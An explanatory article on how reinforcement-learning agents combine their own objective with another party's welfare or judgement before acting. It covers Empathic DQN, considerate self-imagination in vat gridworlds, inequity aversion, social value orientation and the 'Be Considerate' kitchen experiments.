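# How artificial agents judge an action from their own and another's viewpoint before acting

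## What it means to judge an action from two viewpoints

An artificial agent is a program that chooses actions, such as turning a robot's wheels or sending messages on somebody's behalf. Most agents choose by one standard, the objective their designers gave them. A smaller line of research adds a second standard, which is how the action turns out for somebody else or how it looks to them. The agent then uses both standards to decide whether to act. Most of this research belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, and some recent work concerns agents that run on language models. No standard, named method covers the whole idea. Researchers have built it, or more often a part of it, under headings such as empathy and altruism.

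Take a robot that must cross a room where a person is working at a bench. It has four options. It can take the shortcut, close behind the person's chair, or make a detour along the far wall. It can go slowly. Or it can wait, and leave the crossing undone. Suppose that it gives each option two scores, with numbers invented for the example:

| Option | Own score | Other's score |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | −8 |
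| Detour | 6 | −1 |
| Going slowly | 3 | −0.7 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 |

The robot's own score for an action is the action's value under the robot's objective, which here is to get across soon. The other's score is the value the robot assigns to the same action from the person's viewpoint. The robot assigns this value without asking the person, so the −8 may be wrong. The robot would take the shortcut if it used only its own score and would never move if it used only the other's, so it matters how it uses both.

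### Rewards, policies and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, a number like 10 comes from reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the subject as a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action using its policy (the rule that leads from a situation to an action), and receives a new observation, which starts the loop again. A reward function assigns a number to taking a given action in a given situation, or state, and the agent's goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of these numbers. This expected sum is called value, and it includes the rewards that follow a step as well as the reward for the step itself.

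Many of the schemes in this field work with a particular kind of value, the Q-value. It is the total future reward that an agent expects if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then carries on with its policy:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 delayed by five steps is worth about 6, and one delayed by eleven steps is worth about 3. This is one way to calculate the robot's own scores for the detour and for going slowly. The agent learns its Q-values by correcting them after each step. It adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the new state, then moves its old estimate part of the way towards that sum. Once the estimates are good, it can choose the action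 with the highest Q-value without looking ahead.

In the table, waiting has a value of 0 because it means never crossing. Waiting for just one step would have a Q-value of about 9, nearly as good as the shortcut, because the robot could take the shortcut a step later. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) measures an action's effect on another agent as the value of the other's situation if the agent takes the action, minus its value if the agent does nothing. Under that convention, waiting scores 0 for the other by definition, and the shortcut's −8 means that the person ends up 8 worse off than if the robot had stayed where it was.

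The general scheme then has three parts. Two of them are scoring functions, one for the own score and one for the other's score. The third is a combination rule F, which turns the two scores into a decision:

choose the action *a* with the highest F(own score of *a*, other's score of *a*)

The most common F, or rule for combining the two scores, is a weighted sum, (1 − w) × own score + w × other's score. The weight w runs from 0, where the agent ignores the other's score, to 1, where it considers only the other's score. Another kind of F is a veto, which rules out any action if the other's score for it fails a set condition, however high the agent's own score. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions. The same robot may choose different actions under the two rules.

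*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) separates scoring from combining. It uses "empathy" for understanding the other agent's situation and "ethics" for how, or whether, the agent should change its behaviour as a result. The distinction is worth keeping because an agent can understand another's situation well and still respond to it badly. A confidence trickster, for example, estimates his victim's state of mind very well but gives it zero or negative weight.

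A weighted sum also assumes that the robot's 10 and the person's −8 are in the same units. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (2019) gives its agents a shared system of values so that one agent's utility can be compared with another's. This solves the problem within the design, but a real person's annoyance may not convert into a robot's minutes at any fixed rate.

### How the other fares and what the other thinks

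So far, "from the person's viewpoint" has had two meanings. On the welfare reading, the other party's score measures how well they fare if the agent takes the action. On the judgement reading, it measures how they would judge the action, or the agent for taking it. The two readings roughly agree for the shortcut, because a machine rushing past behind someone's chair is bad for their work and also irritates them.

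The welfare and judgement readings can give different answers when a person is helped against his wishes. Suppose the person is carrying a heavy crate and the robot takes it from him. This spares his back, but he had not asked for help, a colleague was watching, and he thinks the robot has made him look feeble. The act might score +3 for welfare and −4 for judgement. An agent built on the welfare reading would take the crate, while one built on the judgement reading would leave it. More exact estimates would not resolve the disagreement, because the two agents are estimating different quantities.

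The two readings can also disagree in the other direction. The person may wave the robot through on the shortcut without noticing that its arm will catch the cable of his lamp, and so approve of an act that will hurt him. Here the judgement reading seems worse, at least if "what the other would think" means what he thinks now, with the information he has. Asking what he would think if he knew about the cable could fix this, but the agent would then have to invent the opinion of a better-informed person who does not exist.

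Few designs account for both the welfare reading and the judgement reading. The agent in *Empathic Autonomous Agents* comes close, since it can model both the other party's utility function and its acceptability function. Utility corresponds fairly well to the welfare reading. Acceptability is close to the judgement reading but not identical, because a person can find an act acceptable and still think less of whoever did it.

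### Where the second viewpoint enters

A designer who has settled on a reading must still decide when to include the other's score. One option is to add a term for the other party to the reward the robot receives after each step of training, so that every pass behind the chair lowers the reward. Such a term, which makes an agent's objective depend on how others are doing, is a social preference. The robot then learns to prefer the detour much as it learns not to drive into walls.

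The other's score can also enter through the policy update. The reward stays the same, and the robot still learns what each crossing is worth to itself. After a stretch of experience, the learning algorithm ordinarily corrects the policy by making an action more likely the better it turned out for the robot. Here, the correction also depends on a second estimate, of how the action turned out for the person. The two estimates can stay separate throughout training, and the designer can inspect each one, but the result is still a single policy that maps situations to actions.

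Finally, an agent can use the other's score as a check just before acting. *Implementing Argumentation-enabled Empathic Agents* (Kampik et al., 2018) gives an algorithm of this kind. The agent finds the actions that are best for itself and checks whether they conflict with the actions that would be best for the other agent. If they do, it applies acceptability rules that return true or false. If the result is true, it goes ahead with its own best actions, and if false, it switches to its part in a course of action that takes both agents' utilities into account. Of the works introduced so far, this algorithm is the closest to the whole scheme because it has two scores, a rule, and a decision before the act.

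Only the check is literally a go or no-go step. Training through the reward or through the update builds the decision into the policy, so when the robot reaches the door it follows that policy without weighing anything. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* belongs with these training methods, although it combines the two viewpoints explicitly. Its weighted average goes into a value function that the agent learns, so the values the agent consults when it acts already include the other's share. (The weighting is set by a "selfishness" parameter, which runs the opposite way from w.) Murphy makes a related distinction, for agents that plan with a model of their world, between planning at decision time and planning in the background.

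The difference matters when someone new takes over the bench. Suppose this person startles easily. A robot with a check needs only a new estimate of the other person's score, which may change its very next decision. A robot with the person's interests trained into it needs more training, unless its original training included people who startle easily and the signs by which to recognise them.

But the check can come too late. When a robot is halfway down a narrow aisle, every remaining option may be bad for the person, including stopping. A policy trained to account for the person's interests can have learned not to enter the aisle. The check also has to estimate the other's score for every action it considers just before the robot moves, so a slow estimation method may be no use.

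### Smith's spectator and Mead's generalized other

Philosophers described checking a planned action from another person's viewpoint long before anyone could program a machine to do it. Adam Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759, revised 1790) that we can judge our own conduct only by stepping out of our own position and looking at that conduct as other people would. "I divide myself, as it were, into two persons," he writes, one who judges and one who is judged. The judge is a "fair and impartial spectator", and we approve of our conduct if we can sympathize with our motives from his position.

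This is the judgement reading, but Smith's method is to put oneself in the other's place. He asks how our conduct would appear to *us* if we were in other people's situation. Estimating the other's score by applying one's own values to the other's situation is called self-projection, and computer scientists have mostly used it for the welfare reading. How an agent estimates the other's score is therefore a separate choice from what that score measures.

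Smith also saw the problem with relying on people's actual opinions. He distinguishes the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness, and his wise man cares far more for the second. This man judges himself less by how others see him than by how they would see him if they were better informed. The same solution was proposed above for the man who had not noticed the cable. It doesn't settle the case of the crate, because a spectator who knew the state of the man's back might side with the robot, while one who thought about his pride might not.

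Smith says we examine our conduct on two occasions, "when we are about to act" and again afterwards, and that the first examination is less reliable. Before we act, passion lets us only glimpse how the action would look to someone else and keeps drawing us back to our own viewpoint. A robot has no passions, but it has a comparable difficulty if it uses its own values to score an action from another person's viewpoint, because it will rate as harmless to the person at the bench anything its own values don't count as harmful.

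The American philosopher George Herbert Mead replaced the impartial judge with the group. His 1925 article, *The Genesis of the Self and Social Control*, uses children's play and games to illustrate how other people's attitudes come to govern what a person does. A child pretending to be a policeman takes on one role at a time, while a child playing first base has to take on the roles of all the other players at once and act according to what they are ready to do. Their organized reactions become a "generalized other" that "accompanies and controls his conduct". Trade works the same way, since making an offer requires taking the attitude of the person receiving it. Mead's idea only partly fits the judgement reading, because by "attitude" he means a readiness to respond, which is broader than approval or blame.

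The "other" in Mead's account need not be impartial. In *Mind, Self, and Society*, he gives the example of a political party member who takes over the attitudes of the whole party and reacts to public questions accordingly. Smith would see this as corruption, since he thought moral sentiments were most at risk when a partial, indulgent spectator is close by and the impartial one is far away. Their accounts therefore imply different choices about whose viewpoint a robot should model. A robot that models the attitudes of the warehouse staff may judge an action quite differently from one that models the view of a disinterested stranger.

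The same book contains the passage closest to a veto. Mead calls the "me", his name for the attitudes of others that a person has taken over, "in a certain sense a censor". It determines which impulses a person can express, but under enough stress it fails and the impulse gets through. The wording calls for some caution because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* explains, the book is a posthumous compilation of student notes and unpublished manuscripts. But Mead wrote the 1925 article himself, and it also describes a censor at the door of our inner conversations.

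### Four positions

Unlike Smith and Mead, a program has to produce a numerical score. The most direct way is to read the other party's rewards and values, but the program usually can't, because, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* points out, they are hard to obtain outside an artificial setting. Researchers disagree mainly about what to do instead. Three of the four positions below concern what the other's score should be. The fourth concerns what power that score should have, and is compatible with any of the others.

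1. The agent should judge the other's situation by its own learned values, as in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, where the learner imagines changing places with the other agent.
2. The agent should estimate what the other actually values, for instance by inferring it from observed behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), and *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) is an early attempt at such a reconstruction.
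3. The agent should predict what the other would think of the act, which calls for some theory of mind, the ability to represent what another party believes, wants or perceives.
4. The agent should let the other's viewpoint block an action outright, whatever that action is worth by the agent's own score.

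## First position: judge the other's situation by the agent's own values

The robot in the workshop never receives the reward of the person at the bench, but it has a record of its own gains and losses. If a swinging door once damaged the robot's arm, the robot has learned a low value for standing behind that door, and it can apply the same value when somebody else stands there. This is self-projection applied to the welfare reading.

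People also judge others' situations by their own values. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* points out that we feel afraid for a tightrope walker because we would be afraid on the rope. Similarly, a robot that has learned that falls damage it could expect them to damage most things with a body. The two parties need to be alike only with respect to the harm in question, and physical harm is the kind they are most likely to share. The agent can apply its values at a first meeting, before it has seen the other make any choices.

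Self-projection also works where behaviour reveals little. A cat that wanders at random shows no preference for staying uninjured, and a person stuck in a water vat cannot show that he wants to get out by walking away. An agent that only inferred wants from actions would learn almost nothing in either case, but an agent that has been injured, or has spent time in a vat, can draw on that experience. Researchers have built both situations as gridworlds, small simulated worlds of square cells for testing learning agents.

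### Changing places with a cat

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* introduced Empathic DQN in 2019. A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that learns to estimate Q-values. The designers of the empathic version were worried about side effects, because a reward for cleaning a room, for example, leaves out many things the robot should avoid, such as vacuuming the cat. They knew of no earlier attempt to build the golden rule into reinforcement learning.

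The agent trains two networks. The first learns ordinary Q-values from the agent's own reward. The second learns empathic values, and the agent picks its actions by these. After each move the program records the new state and also builds a swapped one, in which the robot occupies the cat's position and the cat occupies the robot's. The first network evaluates the swapped state as if the robot were really in it, and the highest Q-value it finds there stands in for the cat's value. The networks then learn towards two targets:

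own target = r + γ × (best Q-value in the new state)

empathic target = (1 − w) × own target + w × γ × (best Q-value in the swapped state)

Here 1 − w is the selfishness parameter. The cat's part contains no immediate reward because the robot has no information about what the cat just received.

Suppose that the robot earns 1 for every step it survives, that γ is 0.9 and w is 0.5, and that it can either close in on the cat or back off. The Q-values here are invented:

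| Move | Reward | Best Q-value, new state | Own target | Best Q-value, swapped state | Empathic target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close in | 1 | 9 | 9.1 | 4 | 6.35 |
| Back off | 1 | 8 | 8.2 | 8 | 7.7 |

Closing in is better for the robot, because the robot may knock the cat out of the room and then be safe from it. In the swapped state, however, the robot is about to be knocked out, and the first network's learned value for that state is only 4. The empathic target for closing in is therefore half of 9.1 plus half of 3.6, or 6.35. If the second network's current estimate for the move is 8, a training correction of one tenth of the gap would lower it to 7.835. After many such corrections the robot backs off, and with these numbers it would do so for any w above 0.2.

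Two features of the formula limit what the robot can foresee. First, both targets use values from the first network, which assume that the agent acts selfishly from the next step onwards. The robot therefore considers the cat only one step ahead, and a later harm counts only if the network already gives the swapped state a low value. Second, the swapped state puts a cat where the robot was, and the first network learned about danger from a cat that wanders at random. The robot therefore estimates the risk of standing near a wandering cat, which may differ from the risk of standing near a robot moving toward a goal.

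In the experiment, the robot and the cat share a small room. When they collide, the one above or to the right hurts the other. The episode ends if the robot is hurt, but if the cat is hurt, it disappears and the episode continues. The robot earns 1 per step for up to 500 steps. Averaged over five runs per setting, robots with a higher w hurt the cat less often, but they also survived for fewer steps and learned more slowly. The cat was the only danger in the room, so a selfish robot could make itself safe by getting rid of it. The less selfish robots did eventually learn to survive without hurting the cat.

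An ordinary DQN with a penalty of 100 for hurting the cat also did less harm. So the result shows that self-projection might provide some of the effect of an explicit rule about cats when the designer forgot to write one, but not that it works better than the rule.

The second experiment concerns a good rather than a harm. A robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. The first battery is worth 1.0 to whoever picks it up, the second 0.9, the third 0.8 and so on. A robot with five batteries would gain 0.5 from a sixth, while a human with one would gain 0.9 from another. The state shows how many batteries each party holds, so when the robot imagines itself in the place of a human with few batteries, it values the next one highly. Robots with a higher w took fewer batteries. The division was most equal at w = 0.5. At w = 0.75 the robot ended up with less than the human, even though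 the human moved at random.

### Values that belong to no task

Empathic DQN scores the other's situation with values learned from the robot's own task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* objects that this assumes the two parties have similar tasks, and instead uses values learned from random rewards. The program generates thirty reward functions, each assigning random numbers between 0 and 1 to state-action pairs. As the agent moves through the real gridworld, it learns a separate set of Q-values for each function. Each update keeps the larger of the old and new estimates, so each value records the best outcome the agent has found it can reach.

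Averaged over the thirty random functions, the values measure roughly how much a party can still do from where it is. Any one function is meaningless as a measure of welfare, since it might reward the agent for standing in a corner. But an agent that can move freely can reach high-reward squares under nearly all thirty functions, while one that is stuck gets only the reward of its own square.

The method then compares each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing at that step. The researchers considered comparing it with the starting state instead, but this would penalize the agent for changes it did not cause. Comparing it with a world in which the agent had never acted would penalize the agent for the same action again at every later step.

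Two terms come out of this comparison. For the side-effect penalty, the agent evaluates its own situation under each random reward function, counts any loss relative to doing nothing, ignores any gain, and averages the results. The empathy term applies the same learned values to the other's situation and averages gains and losses alike. With p for the weight on the penalty and e for the weight on empathy, the total reward is:

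total reward = (task reward − p × side-effect penalty + e × empathy term) ÷ ((p + e) / 2)

Suppose smashing a vat carries a time penalty of 0.01 and a side-effect penalty of 0.1, and that p and e are both 5. If the vat is empty, the total is (−0.01 − 0.5) ÷ 5, or about −0.1. If smashing it frees a person whose situation improves by 4, the total is (−0.01 − 0.5 + 20) ÷ 5, or about 3.9. As a share of the three weights (1, 5 and 5), w is 5/11, or about 0.45.

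The method uses the comparison as a reward during training, although it is named for imagining consequences before acting. The trained agent picks the action with the highest learned value, like any other DQN.

The test worlds are based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. On a 7-by-5 grid, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can walk, wait, or smash all adjacent vats at once. The task reward includes no term for vats or people. An agent that walks into a vat is stuck there until the episode ends, which is how it can learn the value of being trapped. In two of the six worlds, nobody is trapped and the agent should go around the vats. In the other four, a person is trapped in one of the vats.

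The researchers trained agents with parts of the reward removed. The table gives the percentage of vats left standing, followed by the percentage of trapped people rescued.

| World | Task reward only | Task and penalty | Task and empathy | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, nobody trapped | 3.8 | 99.5 | 0.7 | 99.2 |
| Basic, person trapped | 1.3 / 98.7 | 99.7 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.2 / 99.8 |
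| Person off to the side | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.2 / 99.8 |
| C-shaped, nobody trapped | 49.9 | 66.6 | 49.7 | 66.6 |
| C-shaped, person trapped | 50.2 / 0.3 | 73.3 / 0.2 | 49.8 / 99.8 | 50.2 / 99.5 |
| Smash and detour, person trapped | 97.3 / 3.5 | 100 / 0.0 | 56.1 / 100 | 51.9 / 99.7 |

In the basic world, an agent with no concern for anyone rescued 98.7% of people because the occupied vat stood in its way. It rescued nobody when the person was off to the side. A rescue is therefore evidence of concern only if the agent leaves its path to make it, as the agent using the full method did in nearly every episode.

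In every world with a trapped person, the empathy term alone did almost as well as the full method. In the smash-and-detour world, where a careless blow also breaks an empty vat, it left slightly more vats intact than the full method did. The researchers suggest that sparing vats may also be in the other's interest. The penalty is useful when there is nobody to empathize with. In the basic world without a person, the empathy-only agent broke more than 99% of the vats. The full method still broke a third of them in the C-shaped world without a person.

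Empathic DQN reached the goal in all six worlds, but it smashed vats freely and rescued people mainly when they were close to its route. The test is fair for rescue but less so for sparing vats, because Empathic DQN has no term for damage that affects nobody. The results for the new method changed little when the researchers varied p and e between 1 and 20, although at 1 the agent began to smash empty vats to save time.

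Both methods need more information than a robot's own sensors would supply. In Empathic DQN, the robot sees only the 5 by 5 block of squares around it, but hand-written code with access to the cat's position builds the swapped state even when the cat is outside that area. In the vat worlds, the agent sees every object and every other agent. A real robot would have to detect the vat, find the person, and work out what the scene is like from the person's position.

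### Preferences about who gets what

A robot dealing with one cat has only one other score to consider. In a group, an agent may also care how the rewards are divided. Researchers have taken two social preferences about this division from the study of human behaviour and added them to the agent's reward. In their original form, both require the agent to observe everyone else's rewards.

The first is inequity aversion, a model from economics that Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted to reinforcement learning. An agent loses reward for being behind others, which resembles envy, and for being ahead of them, which resembles guilt:

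adjusted reward = own reward − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which they are behind)

If three agents have earned 6, 4 and 2, the first is ahead of the others by 2 and 4, or 3 on average. With β at 0.5, it subtracts half of that average from its own reward, so its 6 is worth 4.5 to it. Rewards in these games arrive at different times, so the agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less.

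Hughes and colleagues tested this in two games for five agents. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns them no reward. When all five agents felt guilt, two of them began cleaning and the group's harvest rose. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so greedy picking permanently ruins a patch. Envy worked better in this game, because a single envious agent could protect the apples by fining those who took too many. Each fine took 1 from the envious agent's reward and 50 from its target's, and the group lost a great deal to fines. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and guilt sustained cooperation only when most of the group felt it.

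The second preference is social value orientation, an angle that describes how someone prefers to divide rewards between self and others. An angle of 0° means keeping everything, 45° means sharing equally, and 90° means giving everything to others. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward in proportion to the gap between its preferred angle and the angle it observes. In their version of Harvest, groups collected 588 in total when every agent was at 0°, 666 when every agent was at 45°, and 1,553 when every agent was at 90°.

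The altruists shared this harvest unequally. On a scale from 0, where one agent gets everything, to 1, where all agents get equal rewards, they scored 0.29, while the selfish groups scored 0.90. Each altruist wanted the apples to go to others, so a few agents specialized in eating them. In Cleanup, groups with mixed orientations averaging 75° earned a higher total reward than pure altruists (1,939 against 564) and shared it more equally (0.87 against 0.41). Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) later found in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that mixed orientations produce different policies across a range of such games.

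### Estimating rewards that nobody reports

Rival car manufacturers have no reason to publish the rewards their vehicles learn from. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) therefore keeps the social preferences but replaces the other agents' rewards with estimates. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies this model to what the others observed and did. When another agent eats an apple, the model estimates the reward the observing agent would have received for eating it.

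An agent can only recognize rewards it has received itself. One that spends all its time cleaning would gradually forget what an apple is worth, so each agent stores up to 2,048 of its own rewarded experiences and keeps training on them. A running total of estimated rewards also undervalues an agent that has just cleaned the river and is about to benefit. An optional look-ahead corrects for this by adding the value of the other's new position, as estimated by the agent's critic, the network that predicts its future returns.

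The estimate can enter learning through the reward, as in the work on inequity aversion, or through the policy update. In the policy update, the agent applies its own reward model and critic to the others' experience, scores how much better each of them did than the critic predicted, and adds these scores to its own. If the agent strips a patch of apples, its critic assigns lower values to the others' positions, which lowers their scores and therefore the total score for that action.

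Mohamed and colleagues tested agents in three games. In Escape Room with five agents, three must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 each, to open a door that gives 10 to everyone standing at it. The best possible total is 17, because two agents gain 10 each and three lose 1 each. Clean Up (also with five agents) and Commons Harvest (with seven) are similar to the games above. The table gives the group's total return, with the return of the worst-off agent in brackets, averaged over eight runs. "Benevolence" means that an agent gains when the others' average outcome rises. Its estimated version is used in the policy update, while estimated inequity aversion is used in the reward, with the look-ahead.

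| Game | No social preference | Benevolence, true rewards | Benevolence, estimated | Inequity aversion, true rewards | Inequity aversion, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room | −0.3 (−0.3) | 17.0 (−1) | 15.7 (−1) | 17.0 (−1) | 17.0 (−1) |
| Clean Up | 248 (5) | 1,530 (0) | 1,286 (83) | 964 (96) | 1,353 (252) |
| Commons Harvest | 211 (28) | 657 (0.6) | 416 (8.5) | −1,935 (−771) | 271 (0.3) |

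Agents that never saw another's reward learned to cooperate. In Escape Room, they matched or nearly matched agents that saw it. Their estimates were worst in Commons Harvest, where the model had to estimate rewards from image features learned for another purpose and the 50-point fine dominated what it learned. In that game, agents given the true rewards earned a clearly higher total under benevolence but did very badly under inequity aversion. Under inequity aversion, they could see exactly how far behind they were, and they almost stopped harvesting or fined one another.

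In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents with estimated rewards collected more than those with true rewards, 1,353 against 964. The researchers think that true rewards make an agent that has just eaten seem much better off than one that is cleaning, so it stops eating, but they have not tested this explanation directly. The comparison also favours the agents with estimated rewards because only they could look ahead, which roughly doubled their total. Without this, they would have collected less than the agents with true rewards, so their advantage probably comes from looking ahead and not from projecting their own values.

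Where the estimate should enter seems to depend on the preference. Inequity-averse agents that used the estimate in the policy update earned nothing in Escape Room. Being ahead does not reduce such an agent's own return. It only shifts credit between scores, so nothing pushes the agent to stop being ahead. Benevolent agents did well with the estimate in the update, at least in small groups. The update averages over the others, so each one counts for less as the group grows, and with twelve agents in Escape Room cooperation disappeared. These comparisons use the best settings found for each version, and those settings differ in more than where the estimate enters.

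### Who does the cleaning

In the Clean Up row, the most productive group was the benevolent agents with true rewards, but its worst-off agent got nothing for the whole run. The richest agent ate a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning, while the two poorest did 96% of it. When benevolent agents used estimated rewards in the policy update, the two poorest still did 89%. Only the inequity-averse agents with estimates and look-ahead came close to sharing the work equally. Their two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, while an equal split among five agents would give two of them 40%.

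Self-projection does not by itself make agents fairer. When Mohamed and colleagues put the same benevolent estimates into the reward instead of the update, the group collected 1,512 and its worst-off agent again got nothing. In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents with estimated rewards doubled the group's total, but their worst-off member earned 8.5, compared with 28 for the worst-off member of a group with no social preference.

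Escape Room shows the problem clearly because some agents must give up reward to pull the lever in every episode. In each group that solved the game, the same three agents did so every time. The researchers then gave each agent a ledger of everyone's estimated returns over past episodes, and gave less weight to new gains by agents that had been ahead. Combined with inequity aversion, this spread the burden so that even the worst-off agent gained 1.3 per episode on average, but the total fell from 17 to 13.1. The agents had become willing to take turns but couldn't agree whose turn it was, because each decided independently whether to pull the lever. Exactly three pulled it at the first step in only 18% of episodes. Giving benevolent agents a shared ledger of true returns made little difference.

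### When the agent sees only part of the map

Like the vat worlds, these experiments let every agent see the whole map. In a further test, the researchers limited each agent's view to a window of 15 by 15 squares. Benevolence in the policy update still worked well. In Clean Up, it produced about as much as before, and more when the agents had memory. In Commons Harvest, benevolent agents without memory collected 646, compared with 187 for agents with no social preference.

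In Clean Up, where agents had only a partial view, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead collected nothing, though their estimated rewards still correlated with the true ones at 0.98 or better. The look-ahead had made inequity aversion work under a full view, but here it caused the failure: agents with true rewards collected 573 without it and nothing with it. It relied on the critic to value a position in a part of the map that the agent might never have seen from there, so the agent reacted to inequalities that did not exist.

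Even when each agent has only a partial view, it still receives every other agent's actions and partial observations during training. A robot in a workshop has no direct access to what the person at the bench sees.

### When the other wants something else

The main objection to self-projection is that the other may not want what the agent wants. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* concedes that a robot gains from plugging itself into a wall socket but a cat does not. Two people may disagree about whether a dish is delicious or disgusting. The golden rule is to treat others as we would like to be treated, but they may need the "platinum rule", which is to treat them as *they* would like to be treated.

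"Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning" responds to this problem by narrowing its claim. It expects physical harm to be bad for many kinds of agent, but task-specific rewards to carry over from one agent to another only rarely. It suggests that an agent could learn which rewards to project onto whom, or that the other party could signal when something has gone badly for it. The paper implements neither idea, and its experiments could not have exposed the problem because the human in the battery game is designed to value batteries exactly as the robot does.

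The self-imagination method goes further by using random rewards, which remove the agent's task from the other's score. The agent no longer assumes that the person in the vat wants to reach the agent's goal. It still assumes that he is better off the more he can do, and that he can do whatever the agent could do in his place. This is plausible for someone who is drowning. But the method would score his rescue just as highly if he had climbed into a dry vat to hide, and no test world includes such a person.

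Of the three groups, only Mohamed and colleagues tested the objection directly. In Clean Up, they made apples worth 2 to two of the five agents and 1 to the other three, so each agent misjudged how much apples were worth to some of the others. The worst-off agent still fared better in groups that used estimated rewards than in groups that used true rewards, at 101 against 1 under benevolence and 224 against 117 under inequity aversion.

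But the agents that could see the difference in value ignored it too. In every group, those that valued apples more ate about as many as the others. Misjudging the value did no harm because no agent acted on the correct one, so the researchers say the experiment cannot show whether self-projection would mislead an agent that would otherwise do so. The disagreement was also mild, since all the agents liked apples and differed only in how much. If another agent's rewards come from entirely different events, a model of one's own reward is no help. For such cases, the researchers propose that an agent start with its own values as a first guess and correct that guess by watching what the other does.

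## Second position: estimate what the other values

A robot without lungs never learns that dust is bad to breathe, so a robot using self-projection would score a dusty route as harmless even if the person at the bench has asthma. Researchers who take the second position therefore want the agent to score an action for the other using the other's own aims.

The same argument applies to deciding which side effects an agent should avoid. A side effect that everybody likes does no harm, and one that pleases one person may hurt another. The agent cannot tell these apart by measuring how much it has changed the room, because whether a change is harmful depends on what the people there are trying to do. A designer can specify these aims, the agent can infer them from people's behaviour, or it can consider several possible sets of aims and give each a probability.

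### Leaving the kitchen fit for others

*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting like a shared student kitchen. The agent cooks alone, and other people come in only after it has finished. They follow fixed policies that the agent cannot influence. Its task is to leave the kitchen in a state that suits them.

Since the agent is unsure what would suit them, it holds a set of value functions with a probability for each. A value function gives the future reward that somebody can expect from each state of the kitchen. The functions may belong to different people, or they may all be guesses about one person. While it works, the agent receives its ordinary reward multiplied by a number α₁. At its last step it also receives

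γ × α₂ × F(final state)

where F summarizes what the value functions give for the state it leaves behind. The researchers call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". Only their ratio affects the agent's choices, so w is α₂ ÷ (α₁ + α₂). Two coefficients of 1 make w 0.5, and a ratio of 1 to 10 makes it about 0.91.

F has three versions. Suppose the workshop robot must decide where to leave a trolley at the end of its shift, and three people are equally likely to need it next. The table uses invented numbers to show the value of the workshop to each of them after the robot has gone.

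| Trolley | Ann | Ben | Carl | Expected value | Worst case | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left where it was | 4 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| By the door | 8 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 3.3 |
| In the middle | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5.3 | 5 | 4.7 |

The expected value is the probability-weighted average, and it is highest for the door. The worst case is the lowest value that any of the functions gives, and it is highest for the middle. The losses-only version caps each person's value at what it was before the robot started, so Ann's gain cannot make up for Carl's loss, and the robot leaves the trolley alone. The robot could still harm Carl in one respect if it compensated him in another.

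A gridworld experiment with six agents and a doll produced the same three patterns. Every agent wanted to play with the doll, and the first to enter had to decide where to leave it. Under the expected-value formula, it put the doll near most of the others. Under the worst-case formula, it minimized the distance for the agent furthest away. Under the losses-only formula, it left the doll where it was, because any move would have hurt one of the six. An agent without the extra reward walked out with the doll.

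The kitchen experiments are the most direct comparison with self-projection. One baseline uses the expected-value formula with the agent's own future values, as if the agent were going to cook the next meal itself. The table gives the extra steps for the agent, then for the next cook.

| Agent's extra reward | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / cannot cook | 0 / cannot cook | 0 / cannot cook | 0 / 0 |
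| Its own future values | 1 / 0 | 1 / cannot cook | 1 / 1 | 1 / −2 |
| The next cook's values | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / −2 |

Closing the fridge saves everyone's salad, and turning on the oven early saves anyone two steps, so in those columns it makes no difference whose values the agent uses. But in the peanut scenario, the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps, while the agent would be satisfied with an ordinary one-step clean. In the salt scenario, the agent is tall, and if it plans for itself it may put the salt on a shelf that takes the shorter cook longer to reach. The formula and the weight are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from whose values the agent considers. The agent knew the next cook's value function for certain in these tests, so the results show how much correct information helps but not how an agent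 would get it.

### How much the caring coefficients change

In a larger gridworld based on Minecraft, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has a single key. When α₂ is 0, the first agent leaves with the key and the second can't make its box. When α₂ is slightly above 0, the first agent returns the key on its way out, which takes almost no extra effort. When α₂ is high, it also carries extra wood to the factory for the second agent. This takes at least as much effort as the second agent would have needed to fetch the wood itself, and the two agents' average reward falls.

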